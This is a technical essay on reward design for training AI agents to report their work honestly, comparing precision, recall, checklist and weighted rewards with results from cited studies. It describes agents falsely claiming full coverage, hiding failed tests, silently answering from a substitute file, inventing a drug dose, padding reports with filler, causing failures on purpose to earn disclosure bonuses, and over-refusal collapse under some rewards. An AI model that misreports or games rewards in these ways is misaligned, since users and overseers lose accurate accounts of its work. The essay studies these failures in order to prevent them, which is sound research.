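In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on short factual questions. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved documents answered 48.8% of the main benchmark's questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly. After training, it answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Training instead with a reward that gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers produced more correct answers (60.3%) but also 39.5% incorrect ones, and almost eliminated abstention. When abstentions and wrong answers receive the same reward, GRPO has nothing to reinforce in a group that contains only those two, just as the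 plain average can't distinguish a false claim from a vague one.

The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining:

| Reward for abstaining | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

They prefer zero, which gives the largest difference between right and wrong answers. But that measure counts abstaining as zero. If a wrong answer did twice as much harm as a right answer did good, +0.5 would score slightly higher than zero (18.9 against 17.8). The best value therefore depends on how much a false claim harms the user.

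Such a reward can lead a model to refuse almost every question, depending on the training setup. KnowRL's reward favors refusing any question that the model has less than a two-thirds chance of answering correctly. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reproduced the method, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions in four of five runs and about 0.2% in the fifth. The fifth run combined an initial round of supervised training with the lower learning rate given in the original paper, and none of the other four had both.

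The usual accuracy score excludes refusals, so it can rise even when a model gives fewer correct answers. On 500 factual questions, the released KnowRL model's score rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, while its correct answers fell from nine to two and its refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%.

A collapse can also make a model abstain on questions it finds easy. Bottman and Oblomkov found that in the mathematics runs with the harshest penalty, the model said "I don't know" to at least 99% of problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. The average success rate was too low for answering to earn more reward than abstaining, and the model generalized from the problems where it was unsure to those where it wasn't.

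Binary RAR's strict reward reduced errors in long answers, but it gives "I don't know" the same reward as a right answer. A model could maximize that reward alone by always abstaining. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of one set of short questions, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The model kept giving correct answers, which they attribute to the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

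These results concern open admissions of ignorance, so they don't justify rewarding vague claims. A user who reads "I don't know whether the service starts" knows to check, but one who reads "the service is now more robust" may think there is no need.

### Penalizing only contradictions

Chen and colleagues also tested a claim score that gave full credit to anything the evidence did not contradict. In the symbols used here, the reward was

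(S + U)/T

This reduces the damage from poor retrieval, because every answer gets the same score if the search finds nothing relevant. But the model learned to write correct statements that were less relevant, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

The ordinary claim score, which gives no credit for unsupported claims, caused a similar drift. The experiment therefore shows only that ignoring missing support didn't fix the irrelevance, not that rewarding unverifiable claims caused it.

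An agent can also exploit this reward by being vague. Vague scores 1.000, the same as Full. Adding ten vague sentences to False success raises its score from 0.900 to 0.950, and unlike filler, these sentences don't have to be true.

### Vagueness or silence?

A low value for unverifiable claims can discourage useful statements. Suppose one of Full's ten claims is that the backup failed because the disk had run out of space. The claim is true, but the log contains only an exit code. Full now has nine supported claims and one unverifiable claim, the same counts as the version of False success that says the service should work as expected. A rule based only on these counts must score the two reports the same, so any value that discourages the empty assurance also discourages the explanation.

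Treating unverifiable claims as contradicted makes this worse. With c = 20, Full's score falls to −11, the same as the original False success, and the agent could raise it to 9 by deleting the explanation. If the penalty for an unverifiable claim is 0.25 instead, Full scores 8.75 and deleting the explanation gains only 0.25 points.

More generally, suppose a claim is true and the record confirms it with probability s, leaving it unverifiable otherwise. If an unverifiable claim costs d, making the claim raises the expected reward when

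s > d/(1 + d)

A penalty of 0.25 discourages only claims that the record would confirm less than 20% of the time. A penalty of 1 raises that threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 20 raises it to 95%. Checkers for factual writing already reject many true claims because they find no evidence for them, and a large penalty would similarly discourage true claims that an agent's log doesn't confirm.

Yang and colleagues describe an agent that said it had added a tooltip in seven places, when one button had received only the supporting import. A good correction still reports the places that did change and flags the button. Withdrawing the whole claim removes the error but also hides real progress from the user.

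If the reward is a sum of claim scores, zero is probably the best starting value for an unverifiable claim. Vague claims then earn nothing, true claims that can't be confirmed aren't penalized, and supported claims still earn more than either. A small penalty makes sense if vague sentences become more common during training. A positive value is hard to justify, since the agent could earn unlimited reward by adding assurances that nobody can check. None of this has been tested on agent reports.

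A developer could get around the limits of a single value by having the checker record why a claim is unverifiable. If the agent could easily have run a check and didn't, a small penalty would encourage it to run the check or say that it hadn't. If the log lost the relevant output, the claim should carry no penalty, because the gap isn't the agent's fault. General praise for the agent's own work could score zero or receive a small penalty, depending on how much of it the report contains.

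Finer labels help only if the checker applies them consistently. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a language model paper, describes a judge that graded research reports as satisfying, partially satisfying or not satisfying each requirement. The middle grade often didn't match expert judgements, so the developers converted the three grades into two reward values and found that training converged faster. "Partially satisfied" is a different judgement from "unverifiable", but a checker could have the same problem when labelling why a claim is unverifiable. Before giving those reasons different reward values, a developer should have people label a sample of unverifiable claims by reason and measure how often the checker's labels match theirs.

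## How can a reward notice what the report leaves out?

Silent and Terse both score 1.0 on precision, although neither tells the user that two tests fail. A stricter checker or a heavier penalty for false claims would not change these scores, because both act only on claims the agent made. To score an omission, a developer needs some measure of what the report should have contained.

### How much of the problem is omission?

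Smyth and colleagues measured omissions separately from false claims in OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks such as auditing a billing service or vetting a collection of proofs. They prompted each agent to say how it had scoped its review. They then searched the record for lines unique to each file and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one. A language model compared this coverage with what the agent told the user.

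Twelve models produced 1,140 runs, and 67.9% of the runs left at least one file untouched. Of these incomplete runs, 52.8% falsely claimed full coverage, 27.5% did not mention the gap, and 19.6% admitted it. The models differed greatly in how they misled the user:

| Model | Incomplete runs | Falsely claimed full coverage | Left the gap out | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
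| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| All twelve models | 774 | 409 | 213 | 152 |

A precision-style reward could penalize the false coverage claim in all 36 of Opus 5's misleading runs, but in only 8 of Grok-4.6's 62. It might also make Opus 5 behave more like Grok-4.6, because deleting the false claim would restore the score just as much as correcting it.

The gaps often hid important defects. Each task contained one to four planted defects, and agents that had touched every file missed 32.4% of them. The rate was 42.0% for agents that did not mention the gap in their coverage and 58.2% for agents that falsely claimed full coverage. Agents that admitted the gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete. These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use, because the researchers made the tasks demanding,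 partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents say when they can't finish the work, whereas an agent in OverclaimBench could have finished it. The study gave 11 models 200 tasks with a built-in obstacle, such as a broken file reader or a document that did not exist. On average, agents failed to report a broken file reader in 62.5% of runs and a missing download tool in 72.1%. The logs often show that the agent had noticed the problem. One agent searched for a drug dose, logged "Dose found: None", and then gave the user a specific number.

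In another group of tasks, the agent could not open the requested file, but a readable file with a similar name was in the same folder. In 53.6% of runs, agents answered from the second file without saying so. A claim checker could easily miss this because the report makes no claim about the substitution, even though the user needed to know about it. If the report gives a revenue figure, the checker may find that figure in the log and mark the claim supported, although the figure came from the wrong file.

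### Recall by count

The simplest recall-style score sets a target number of supported claims, K. Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced it in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024), a study of how to evaluate long factual answers. An answer earns recall in proportion to its supported claims until it reaches the target:

Recall@K = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of this recall and the precision P = S/T:

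F1@K = 2 · P · Recall@K / (P + Recall@K)

The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low, so a report can no longer score well with only one certain claim. The table gives the six sample reports' scores for three targets.

| Report | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| False success | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Silent | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Terse | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
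| Padded | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Vague | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With K = 10, Full scores highest and Terse lowest, which improves on the plain average. But Padded, which hides every failure and lies about the tests, scores 0.98, and Silent scores 0.75. Silent could reach 1.00 by adding any four true claims, such as the names of four files it opened. F1@K measures how much the agent said, so a report can score well without mentioning any failures.

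The target K also has to be almost exactly right. Full is the sole winner only when K is between 7 and 10. Silent ties with Full below that range, and Padded wins above it.

Below the target, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(T + K)

which is twice the smoothed average with K in place of 1. One more claim raises the expected score if its chance q of being supported exceeds S/(T+K), which is always less than one half. For Silent with K = 10, the threshold is 37.5%, so the agent gains by adding a guess that is more likely to be wrong than right. Once the report has K supported claims, the score depends only on precision, and the agent's incentives are those of the plain average.

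*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* shows how much the choice of K affects evaluation results. The study set K to the median number of claims per answer across the models it compared, so adding a model could change every model's score. The same biographies from the untrained model scored 0.442 with K = 5 and 0.331 with K = 29. One method's only significant gain on biographies disappeared when K rose from 20 to 23.

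A fixed K is even harder to defend for agent reports. A report on a typo fix may need two claims, while a report on a database migration may need thirty. An agent trained on both with K = 10 would learn to pad the typo report and would have no reason to go past ten claims on the migration.

### Recall by checklist

A checklist of particular facts replaces the target number. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, whose method is called KLCF, builds one for each training question before reinforcement learning starts. The original model answers the question eight times. A second model splits the answers into claims, and a third checks them against Wikipedia. The researchers keep the supported claims and remove duplicates and unimportant items. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced about 38 true claims per question to a checklist of about 11.

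During training, a checker labels each item on the list as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Two of the reward's terms use these labels:

checklist recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

checklist precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

A separate model scores the truth of all the claims in the answer, because a checklist misses false claims about anything not on it. Smaller reward terms cover format, length and general quality.

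KLCF includes a rare direct comparison of precision, counting and checklist rewards. Training with each reward started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and used GRPO. The recall and precision in the table come from one set of questions, and the win rate comes from another. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | Recall@32 | Precision | Win rate |
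|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.503 | 0.532 | – |
| Precision | 0.472 | 0.647 | 29.6% |
| Precision and number of claims | 0.616 | 0.568 | 70.3% |
| KLCF | 0.663 | 0.597 | 79.3% |

The precision reward made answers more accurate but less complete, and the judge usually preferred the original answers. Counting claims reversed the loss of recall but lowered precision somewhat. KLCF beat counting on all three measures, though its extra terms may account for part of the lead.

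An ablation better isolates the effect of the checklist's recall term. Starting from a different model, the researchers removed that term and kept the other two factuality terms in the same proportion. Recall@32 fell from 0.681 to 0.434 and the win rate fell from 94.6% to 49.2%, while precision rose from 0.552 to 0.679. Without the recall term, the model could again score well by leaving things out, even though the checklist still penalized it for getting items wrong.

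KLCF's method for finding checklist items would work badly for agent failures, because it relies on the model mentioning each fact at least once. Only 3 of the reports from GPT-5.6-luna's 78 incomplete OverclaimBench runs disclosed that the review was incomplete. At that rate, eight independent reports on an incomplete review would all omit this fact 73% of the time, and the checklist would then omit it too.

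A better precedent is RioRAG, introduced in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025). It trains a model to answer questions from web pages and takes the checklist from those pages, much as a developer could take one from an agent's log. A language model extracts short facts from each page separately, then merges them into one list without duplicates. The reward is the share of the list that the answer covers, but it shrinks exponentially as the answer grows past a length limit.

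The trained model covered 72.8% of the expected facts on a standard test, compared with 49.6% for a model given the pages without this training. When the researchers built the checklist from whole pages, without first extracting facts, coverage was only 37.0%, so training on a poor checklist can apparently be worse than not training. When they removed the length limit, answers grew much longer, the reward hardly changed, and coverage on the test was 56.2%. A recall-style reward therefore needs something to control length.

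### What belongs on an agent's checklist?

An item belongs on the checklist if it would change what the user believes or does next. Most such items leave traces in the record:

| Where to look | What to list | What to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Failed commands | Failures that still matter when the agent stops | A mistyped command that worked on the second try |
| Unmet requirements | Any part of the request that the record does not show as done | A step that the user later cancelled |
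| Reverted changes | Requested work that the agent made and then undid | Temporary debugging code |
| Substitutions | A file, tool or data source that replaced the one requested | An equivalent command with the same result |

In the sample episode, the failed commands show the broken backup and the two failing tests. No command failed because of the unconverted file, so someone has to compare the request with the final state to find it.

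Exit codes alone would make a poor checklist. A search command commonly returns an error code when it finds nothing, which may be the result the agent wanted. If every error code became a checklist item, the agent would learn to write long lists of harmless errors, and the failing tests would be as hard to find as they are among Padded's filler claims. KLCF's filter, which kept fewer than a third of the true claims, is a useful model for shortening the list. The remaining items may still deserve different weights, which the next section discusses.

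The checker also has to decide what counts as mentioning an item. Smyth and colleagues accepted a paraphrase if a reader would recognize the same problem from its mechanism, file or symptom. Under that standard, "two tests in the loader fail" would count but "some issues may remain" would not. If general warnings counted, an agent could satisfy any checklist with a single one.

Building the list before any model reads the report is safer, because a confident report might lead the model to treat a failure as unimportant. For the same reason, the list should come from commands, outputs and the final state of the files, without the agent's commentary.

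Using the share of items disclosed as the score creates two further problems. If an episode has no failures, the share is zero divided by zero, and scoring that as 0 would penalize an agent that had no failures to disclose. An agent could also leave out a serious failure and raise its score by disclosing trivial ones. For example, if it omits one failing test but runs nine commands that are bound to fail and discloses them all, it scores 90%. Counting omissions avoids both problems, because an episode with no failures has no omissions and disclosing extra failures doesn't change the count.

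### A penalty for omissions or a bonus for disclosures?

Suppose an episode has m reportable items, of which the report discloses D and omits O. A developer could take away p points for each omission or add b points for each disclosure. Because D = m − O, the bonus can be rewritten as

b·D = b·m − b·O

Once the episode is over, m is fixed, so a bonus and a penalty of the same size give the agent the same reason to disclose. The bonus differs from the penalty by the term b·m, which rewards the agent for having failures to disclose.

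This term matters under GRPO because each attempt at a prompt is a separate episode with its own failures. A seventh report, Clean, comes from an attempt in which the backup, the migration and all the tests succeeded, and the agent accurately said so in ten claims. The next table compares it with three of the sample reports, scoring each by the plain average plus a bonus or minus a penalty of 0.2 per item.

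| Attempt | Reward with bonus | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | −0.45 | 1.0 | +0.99 |
| Full | 1.6 | +1.71 | 1.0 | +0.99 |
| Silent | 1.0 | −0.45 | 0.4 | −0.84 |
| False success | 0.9 | −0.81 | 0.3 | −1.15 |

With the bonus, training lowers the probability of the flawless attempt as much as that of the attempt that hid three failures. It also reinforces everything in Full's episode, including the commands that caused the failures. With the penalty, both honest attempts have the same positive advantage, and the task reward can then favor the one that succeeded.

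An agent can also cause a failure on purpose to earn the bonus for disclosing it. For example, it can use one command to try to open a file that doesn't exist, then truthfully report the error. If the developer rewards any admission instead of checking it against a list, the agent can simply invent a failure and keep the bonus whenever the checker accepts the confession. If the developer penalizes omissions instead, an invented confession removes no omission and risks a contradicted verdict.

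A bonus becomes safe if all the reports in a group describe the same episode. The developer would stop the agent when the work is done, sample several reports from that point, and compare only those. Then b·m is the same for every report and disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. Each report takes little compute to generate, and the update changes only how the agent describes its work. But the agent doesn't learn to work in ways that make accurate reports easier to write, such as saving its test output.

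#### How large should the penalty be?

How large the penalty for an omission must be depends on the rule for combining the claims. Under the smoothed average, Full scores 10/11, or 0.909, and every report scores below 1 however much filler it contains. With a penalty of 0.1 per omission, any report on this episode that leaves out an item scores below 0.9, and so below Full. Under the sum, each filler claim adds one point, so ten more of them would offset a ten-point penalty. No fixed penalty is large enough under that rule unless the developer also caps the credit for supported claims.

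A penalty for omissions can also correct the strict rule's bias toward short reports. At FaithDetector's error rates, Terse scored 0.18 higher than Full, so a penalty of 0.07 for each of Terse's three omissions would put Full ahead.

Silence may earn something elsewhere, for example if a judge of general quality prefers reports without bad news. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, give a condition for deterring this kind of behavior in a model of one agent auditing another. If misreporting gains V when it goes unnoticed and costs L when the auditor detects it, which happens with probability d, then honesty pays when

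d·(V + L) ≥ V

leaving aside the cost of writing the report. In their model, an agent that is caught loses the gain as well. When a developer simply adds reward terms together, the agent keeps the judge's bonus even if the checklist catches the omission, so the condition becomes d·L ≥ V. For a judge's bonus of 0.1, the penalty must be at least 0.125 if the checklist catches 80% of omissions, and 0.5 if it catches 20%.

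#### Giving training something to reinforce

An omission penalty, like any other rule, can't teach disclosure when every attempt in a group hides the failure, which could happen often. In a follow-up test that Guo and colleagues presented in 2026, an agent with a broken file reader failed to report the problem in 92.5% of runs. At that rate, if the attempts were independent, 73% of groups of four would contain no honest report.

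Giving the agent a dedicated tool for reporting failure may be a remedy. In the same test, this tool cut the rate of unreported failures to 25.0%, and at that rate fewer than 1% of groups would lack an honest report. The reporting tool helped much less when the obstacle was a missing download tool, cutting the rate only from 97.5% to 87.5%.

Instructions and formats also affect the rate of concealment. In the original study, telling agents not to guess and to report anything abnormal lowered one model's rate from 77.5% to 30.0%. For the same model, requiring answers in a strict format, such as a multiple-choice letter, raised the rate from 52.5% to 87.5%. A report template with fields only for results would probably have a similar effect, so a developer should include a field for what failed or remains undone.

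The checklist should also cover many kinds of failure. GPT-5, whose developer had trained it against deception, never concealed that a requested document did not exist, but it failed to report a missing download tool in 72.5% of runs. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier reduced its o3 model's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three later GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Training an agent to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it stopped early on a tedious task.

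### When can a reader treat silence as bad news?

A reader who is suspicious enough might not need a checklist. Economists have studied this possibility in markets where a seller can hide unfavorable information. In models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981, the seller knows a product's quality and can prove any true claim about it, and buyers know this.

A seller with the best product will reveal its quality, since a silent seller would get only an average price. Buyers then know that no silent seller has the best product, so they offer silent sellers less. That gives the seller with the second-best product a reason to speak, and so on until every seller except the one with the worst product has a reason to speak. Buyers can therefore assume that a silent seller has the worst product. Economists call this process unraveling.

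If a user knows that the agent ran the tests, the same reasoning applies to Silent. An agent with 48 passing tests would have reported them, so the user should assume that something failed.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why this can break down. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarizes the later literature, unraveling fails when the seller may have no evidence and can't prove that it has none. A seller with bad news can then pass for one with no news. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, build on an equation for the resulting cutoff τ, below which an informed seller stays silent. Without disclosure costs, it is

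q·(E[x] − τ) = (1 − q)·∫F(x)dx, integrated up to τ

Here q is the probability that the seller is uninformed, x is the quality, E[x] is its average, and F(x) is the probability that quality is at most x. If quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the solution is

τ = √q / (1 + √q)

When q is zero, the cutoff is also zero and everyone discloses. But even a small chance that the seller is uninformed lets many informed sellers conceal what they know. If that chance is 1%, the worst 9% of informed sellers stay silent. At 10%, the worst 24% do.

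Users of agents face the same ambiguity when a report doesn't mention the tests, because the agent might have seen two failures or might never have run them. Unlike Dye's seller, though, an agent can use its log to prove that it has no test results. If every report must either give the test result or state that the agent didn't run the tests, an honest agent can always fill in the field with something it can prove, so a blank field is grounds for suspicion.

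Bańka and Chudziak tested a rule of this kind with two language-model agents, a trader and a risk manager. The risk manager rejected borderline trades that arrived without checkable claims about their purpose and risk. When the trader could send only the trade itself, the risk manager approved far fewer of these trades, even though all of them complied with the limits. When the trader could add structured claims, approvals recovered and bad approvals stayed rare. A reader who treats missing information as a bad sign therefore also rejects good work, unless the agent has an easy way to show that the work is good.

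Disclosure may also have a cost. In the framework of Bertomeu and colleagues, sellers disclose only if the price they would get, minus this cost, exceeds the price they would get by staying silent. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a cost of 0.1 keeps the worst 20% silent even when buyers know that every seller is informed. Agents have a similar reason to stay silent if their grader marks down admitted failures, as the customer-service judges in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* did. Such a grader is much less suspicious of silence than the buyers that unraveling requires, but an omission penalty still lowers the agent's reward for staying silent.

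Penalties for silence can backfire in these models. *Damages and Materiality* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) discusses a 2017 result by Dye in which higher damages for hiding bad news lead to less disclosure. Buyers expect compensation if they overpay, so they offer silent sellers more, which makes silence more attractive. Later models reverse the result, for example when managers' own reputations suffer. An omission penalty in training does not compensate the user, so it should not make silence more attractive in this way.

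### Penalizing only what the agent saw

Many disclosure models assume that a court eventually learns exactly what the seller knew. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski call this assumption delayed omniscience and consider it hard to justify for companies. It is often realistic for agents, because a complete log shows which outputs reached the model. A developer can use the log to tell whether an agent withheld a result or never received it, which buyers in Dye's model can't tell about a silent seller.

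An agent can't learn to report facts it doesn't have. In OverclaimBench, agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects when they had read all the relevant lines, but only 1.8% when they had not. If the report reward penalized every missing defect, most penalties for unread defects would fall on agents that didn't know about them. Their easiest way to avoid the penalty would be to guess, or to warn about every common type of defect in every report.

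However, the agent does know which files it skipped. For each unread file, the report should say that the agent did not review it, whether or not the file contains a defect. Smyth and colleagues followed this principle in their labels, judging whether each agent disclosed its incomplete coverage and measuring missed defects separately.

If a reward penalizes an agent only for omitting problems it saw, the agent could benefit from not running tests that might fail. The omission penalty alone doesn't create this incentive, because disclosing a failure carries no penalty. But if a failed test lowers another part of the reward, the agent can protect that part by skipping the test, and its report will omit nothing it saw. Listing unmet requirements removes this incentive when the user asked for the tests. When the user didn't, the agent can still skip them, but any claim that the code works would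 then be unverifiable and should earn no reward.

A developer can test mechanically whether the agent saw a failure. Smyth and colleagues counted a defect as read only if every line needed to identify it appeared in the output that reached the agent. Similarly, a failed command would count as seen only if its error message or exit code appeared there. If the tool cut off a long output before the line "2 failed", the agent did not see the failure, though it may have seen that the output was incomplete. This test can't detect whether the agent noticed a line among thousands of others. The penalty should probably apply anyway, since training can teach an agent to check the result before it writes the report.

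When an agent delegates part of its work to subagents, the log has to show which agent saw what. OverclaimBench combined the files read by the main agent with those read by its subagents. This is reasonable for measuring coverage but would be unfair as a basis for penalties. If a subagent saw two tests fail and told the main agent that everything passed, the main agent never had the information. The omission is in the subagent's message, so the developer should score that message as a separate report.

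## How much more should a claim of completion weigh than a trivial one?

The rules that count claims have so far weighted them equally, which is why Padded scores 0.967 on the plain average. The user would rather have a correct account of the tests than its 29 true claims. Overstated success is also the most common fault in the agent reports that users have disputed, so equal weights reduce the effect of the errors a developer most wants to remove.

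Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues measured this dilution in factual answers in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025). They had GPT-4o write paragraph-long answers and then change only the most important fact, such as the number of planets in an answer to "How many planets are in the solar system?" For questions with a single answer, falsifying that fact lowered the share of supported claims only from 82.6% to 76.6%. Among the claims a model labelled vital to the question, the share fell from 72.8% to 48.7%.

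The obvious remedy is a weighted average:

Σ wᵢ·sᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of claim i, and sᵢ is 1 if the claim is supported and 0 otherwise. If "all tests pass" has a weight of 10 and every other claim a weight of 1, False success drops from 0.90 to 9/19, or 0.47. But Padded still gets 29/39, or 0.74.

With one false claim of weight w and n supported claims of weight 1, the score is n/(n + w). To reach a score of x, the agent needs

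n = w·x/(1 − x)

so a weight ten times larger only means that the agent needs ten times as many true claims. False success gets back to 0.90 with 81 filler claims, which a long log can easily supply. The heavier weight also makes each filler claim more valuable. Adding one to False success raises its score by 0.009 under equal weights and by 0.026 when the false claim has a weight of 10.

### Fixed shares and gates

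A developer can instead divide the claims into classes and give each class a fixed share of the reward. Suppose critical claims, which tell the user whether the requested work succeeded, are worth 60% and all other claims 40%:

0.6·(supported critical claims / critical claims) + 0.4·(other supported claims / other claims)

The 29 true claims in Padded can then add at most 0.4 in total. A gate on critical claims goes further and sets the whole reward to zero if the record contradicts any critical claim. Otherwise, the reward is the report's plain average.

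| Filler claims added to False success | Equal weights | Weight 10 | Weight 100 | 60% share | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.474 | 0.083 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 20 (Padded) | 0.967 | 0.744 | 0.225 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.991 | 0.916 | 0.522 | 0.400 | 0 |

Fixed shares stop filler from diluting the critical class, but claims within that class can still dilute one another. Splitting "all tests pass" into one claim per test would raise the score of False success to 0.975. Each requirement should therefore get a single verdict, which is "supported" only if every part of the statement is supported.

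An honest report also loses much less reward under a gate on a few critical claims than under a gate on every claim. At FaithDetector's error rates, Full has an expected reward of 0.80 when all ten of its claims have to pass and 0.94 when only its two critical claims do. False success has an expected reward of 0.13 under the gate on critical claims. With this gate, adding ordinary claims to an honest report no longer increases its risk of getting zero reward.

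The list of critical claims has to stay short, though, because a gate gives zero to any answer with an unsupported claim on that list. In tests by Wanner and colleagues, 45% of the unaltered single-answer responses had at least one unsupported vital claim, as did 53% of the responses to open-ended questions, which averaged about eleven vital claims each.

### Vital facts and point scales

In the early 2000s, the US standards agency NIST faced a similar problem in TREC, its long-running series of evaluations of search and question-answering systems. It wanted to score answers to questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes the pilot for the method that TREC used in 2003. An assessor lists the facts that answers might contain and marks as vital those that a good answer must include. Later papers call the rest "okay".

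Recall is the share of vital facts that the answer includes. An okay fact earns no recall, but every listed fact in the answer, vital or okay, entitles it to 100 characters of text. An answer within its allowance has a precision of 1. A longer one has a precision of allowance/length. The final score combines precision P and recall R:

F = (β² + 1)·P·R / (β²·P + R)

The pilot set β to 5, which makes recall five times as important as precision. It used answer length in place of ordinary precision because assessors found it impractical to list every fact in an answer.

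In the sample episode, the failing tests and the unconverted file would count as vital and the failed backup as okay. Every report except Full would score zero, because none of the others mentions a vital fact. If Full is 600 characters long and matches three listed facts, it has a precision of 0.5 and a score of 0.96. Adding twenty filler claims of 60 characters each would lower the score to 0.84, so this method does penalize trivial claims. Its weakness for this purpose is that it penalizes a false statement no more than a true one of the same length.

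The strict split between vital and okay also made scores unstable. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, give the example of a question about the F16 whose only vital fact was that the first ones were built in 1974, so any answer without that fact scored zero. The median system scored zero on 22 of the 50 questions in 2003. With zeros this common, all the answers in a GRPO training group would often score zero, leaving no differences to learn from.

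Lin and Demner-Fushman asked nine more people to label the facts and weighted each fact by how many of the ten assessors called it vital. The number of questions with a median score of zero fell to 17 for 2003 and from 41 to 23 for 2004. Adding a second assessor produced most of the gain in agreement, and about five assessors were enough for most of the reduction in zeros. TREC adopted these weights in 2006. Dang and Lin found in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* that the weights made the evaluation more stable and better at distinguishing between systems, with little extra work.

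HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians, uses points instead of two classes. Each conversation has its own criteria, with positive points for things a reply should do and negative points for things it should not. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria that apply, divided by the total of the positive points. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that strong average scores on HealthBench hide weak performance in emergencies.

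A similar scale for the sample episode might give 10 points for reporting the failing tests, 10 for the unconverted file and 5 for the failed backup, and take away 10 for saying all the tests pass. Full scores 1.0, Vague scores 0.2, Silent and Terse score 0, and False success and Padded score −0.4. Filler has no effect because no criterion covers it. The negative points make a lie score lower than silence, which a list of things to mention can't do alone.

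Turning the scale into a reward can easily erase that distinction. Some implementations raise every negative score to zero, which would give False success the same score as Silent. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by giving credit for each bad thing an answer does not do. False success would then score 0, Silent 10/35 and Full 1.

### Do fixed weights or a judge's overall score work better?

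Someone has to either choose those points or let a judge weigh everything at once. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Rubrics as Rewards* by training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own checklist. One reward was a fixed weighted average, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. For the other, a judge read the whole checklist, including the importance labels, and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

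The judge's score gave the strongest results overall, and Gunjal and colleagues warn that fixed weights "can be brittle". The importance labels made little difference in a separate comparison on HealthBench, where a model trained without them scored 38.8% and one trained with them scored 37.2%. The fixed weights may have been too close together to matter much, since meeting four optional criteria makes up for missing an essential one.

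*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether larger weights would help, and its results are the best evidence on the choice between weights and classes. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical checklists and measured how much of HealthBench's ordinary checklists the answers covered and how well they met separate physician-written criteria for getting the main decision right. The training never used those separate criteria.

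| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Checklist coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Judge's overall score on the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a failure condition | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One rewritten group for everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |

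After training on the weighted sum, the model covered more of the checklist but became much worse at the main decision. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The researchers had found this incentive before training by editing the original model's answers to 300 cases. Naming one more checklist item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

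Tripling the weight of the critical criteria did not help. They made up 13.5% of the checklist. If all criteria had started with equal weights, tripling the critical ones and removing duplicates and formatting items would have given the critical criteria roughly 38% of the positive points, so more than half of the reward would still have come from other criteria. Grouping worked better because a criterion then earned little unless the rest of its group was also satisfied.

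None of the rewards brought the model back to its original 54.1, since credit still added up across groups and extra material still earned reward. Strictness did not explain the gain, because groups that gave partial credit did about as well (36.3). The practical drawback of putting everything in a single group was that all the answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the GRPO groups.

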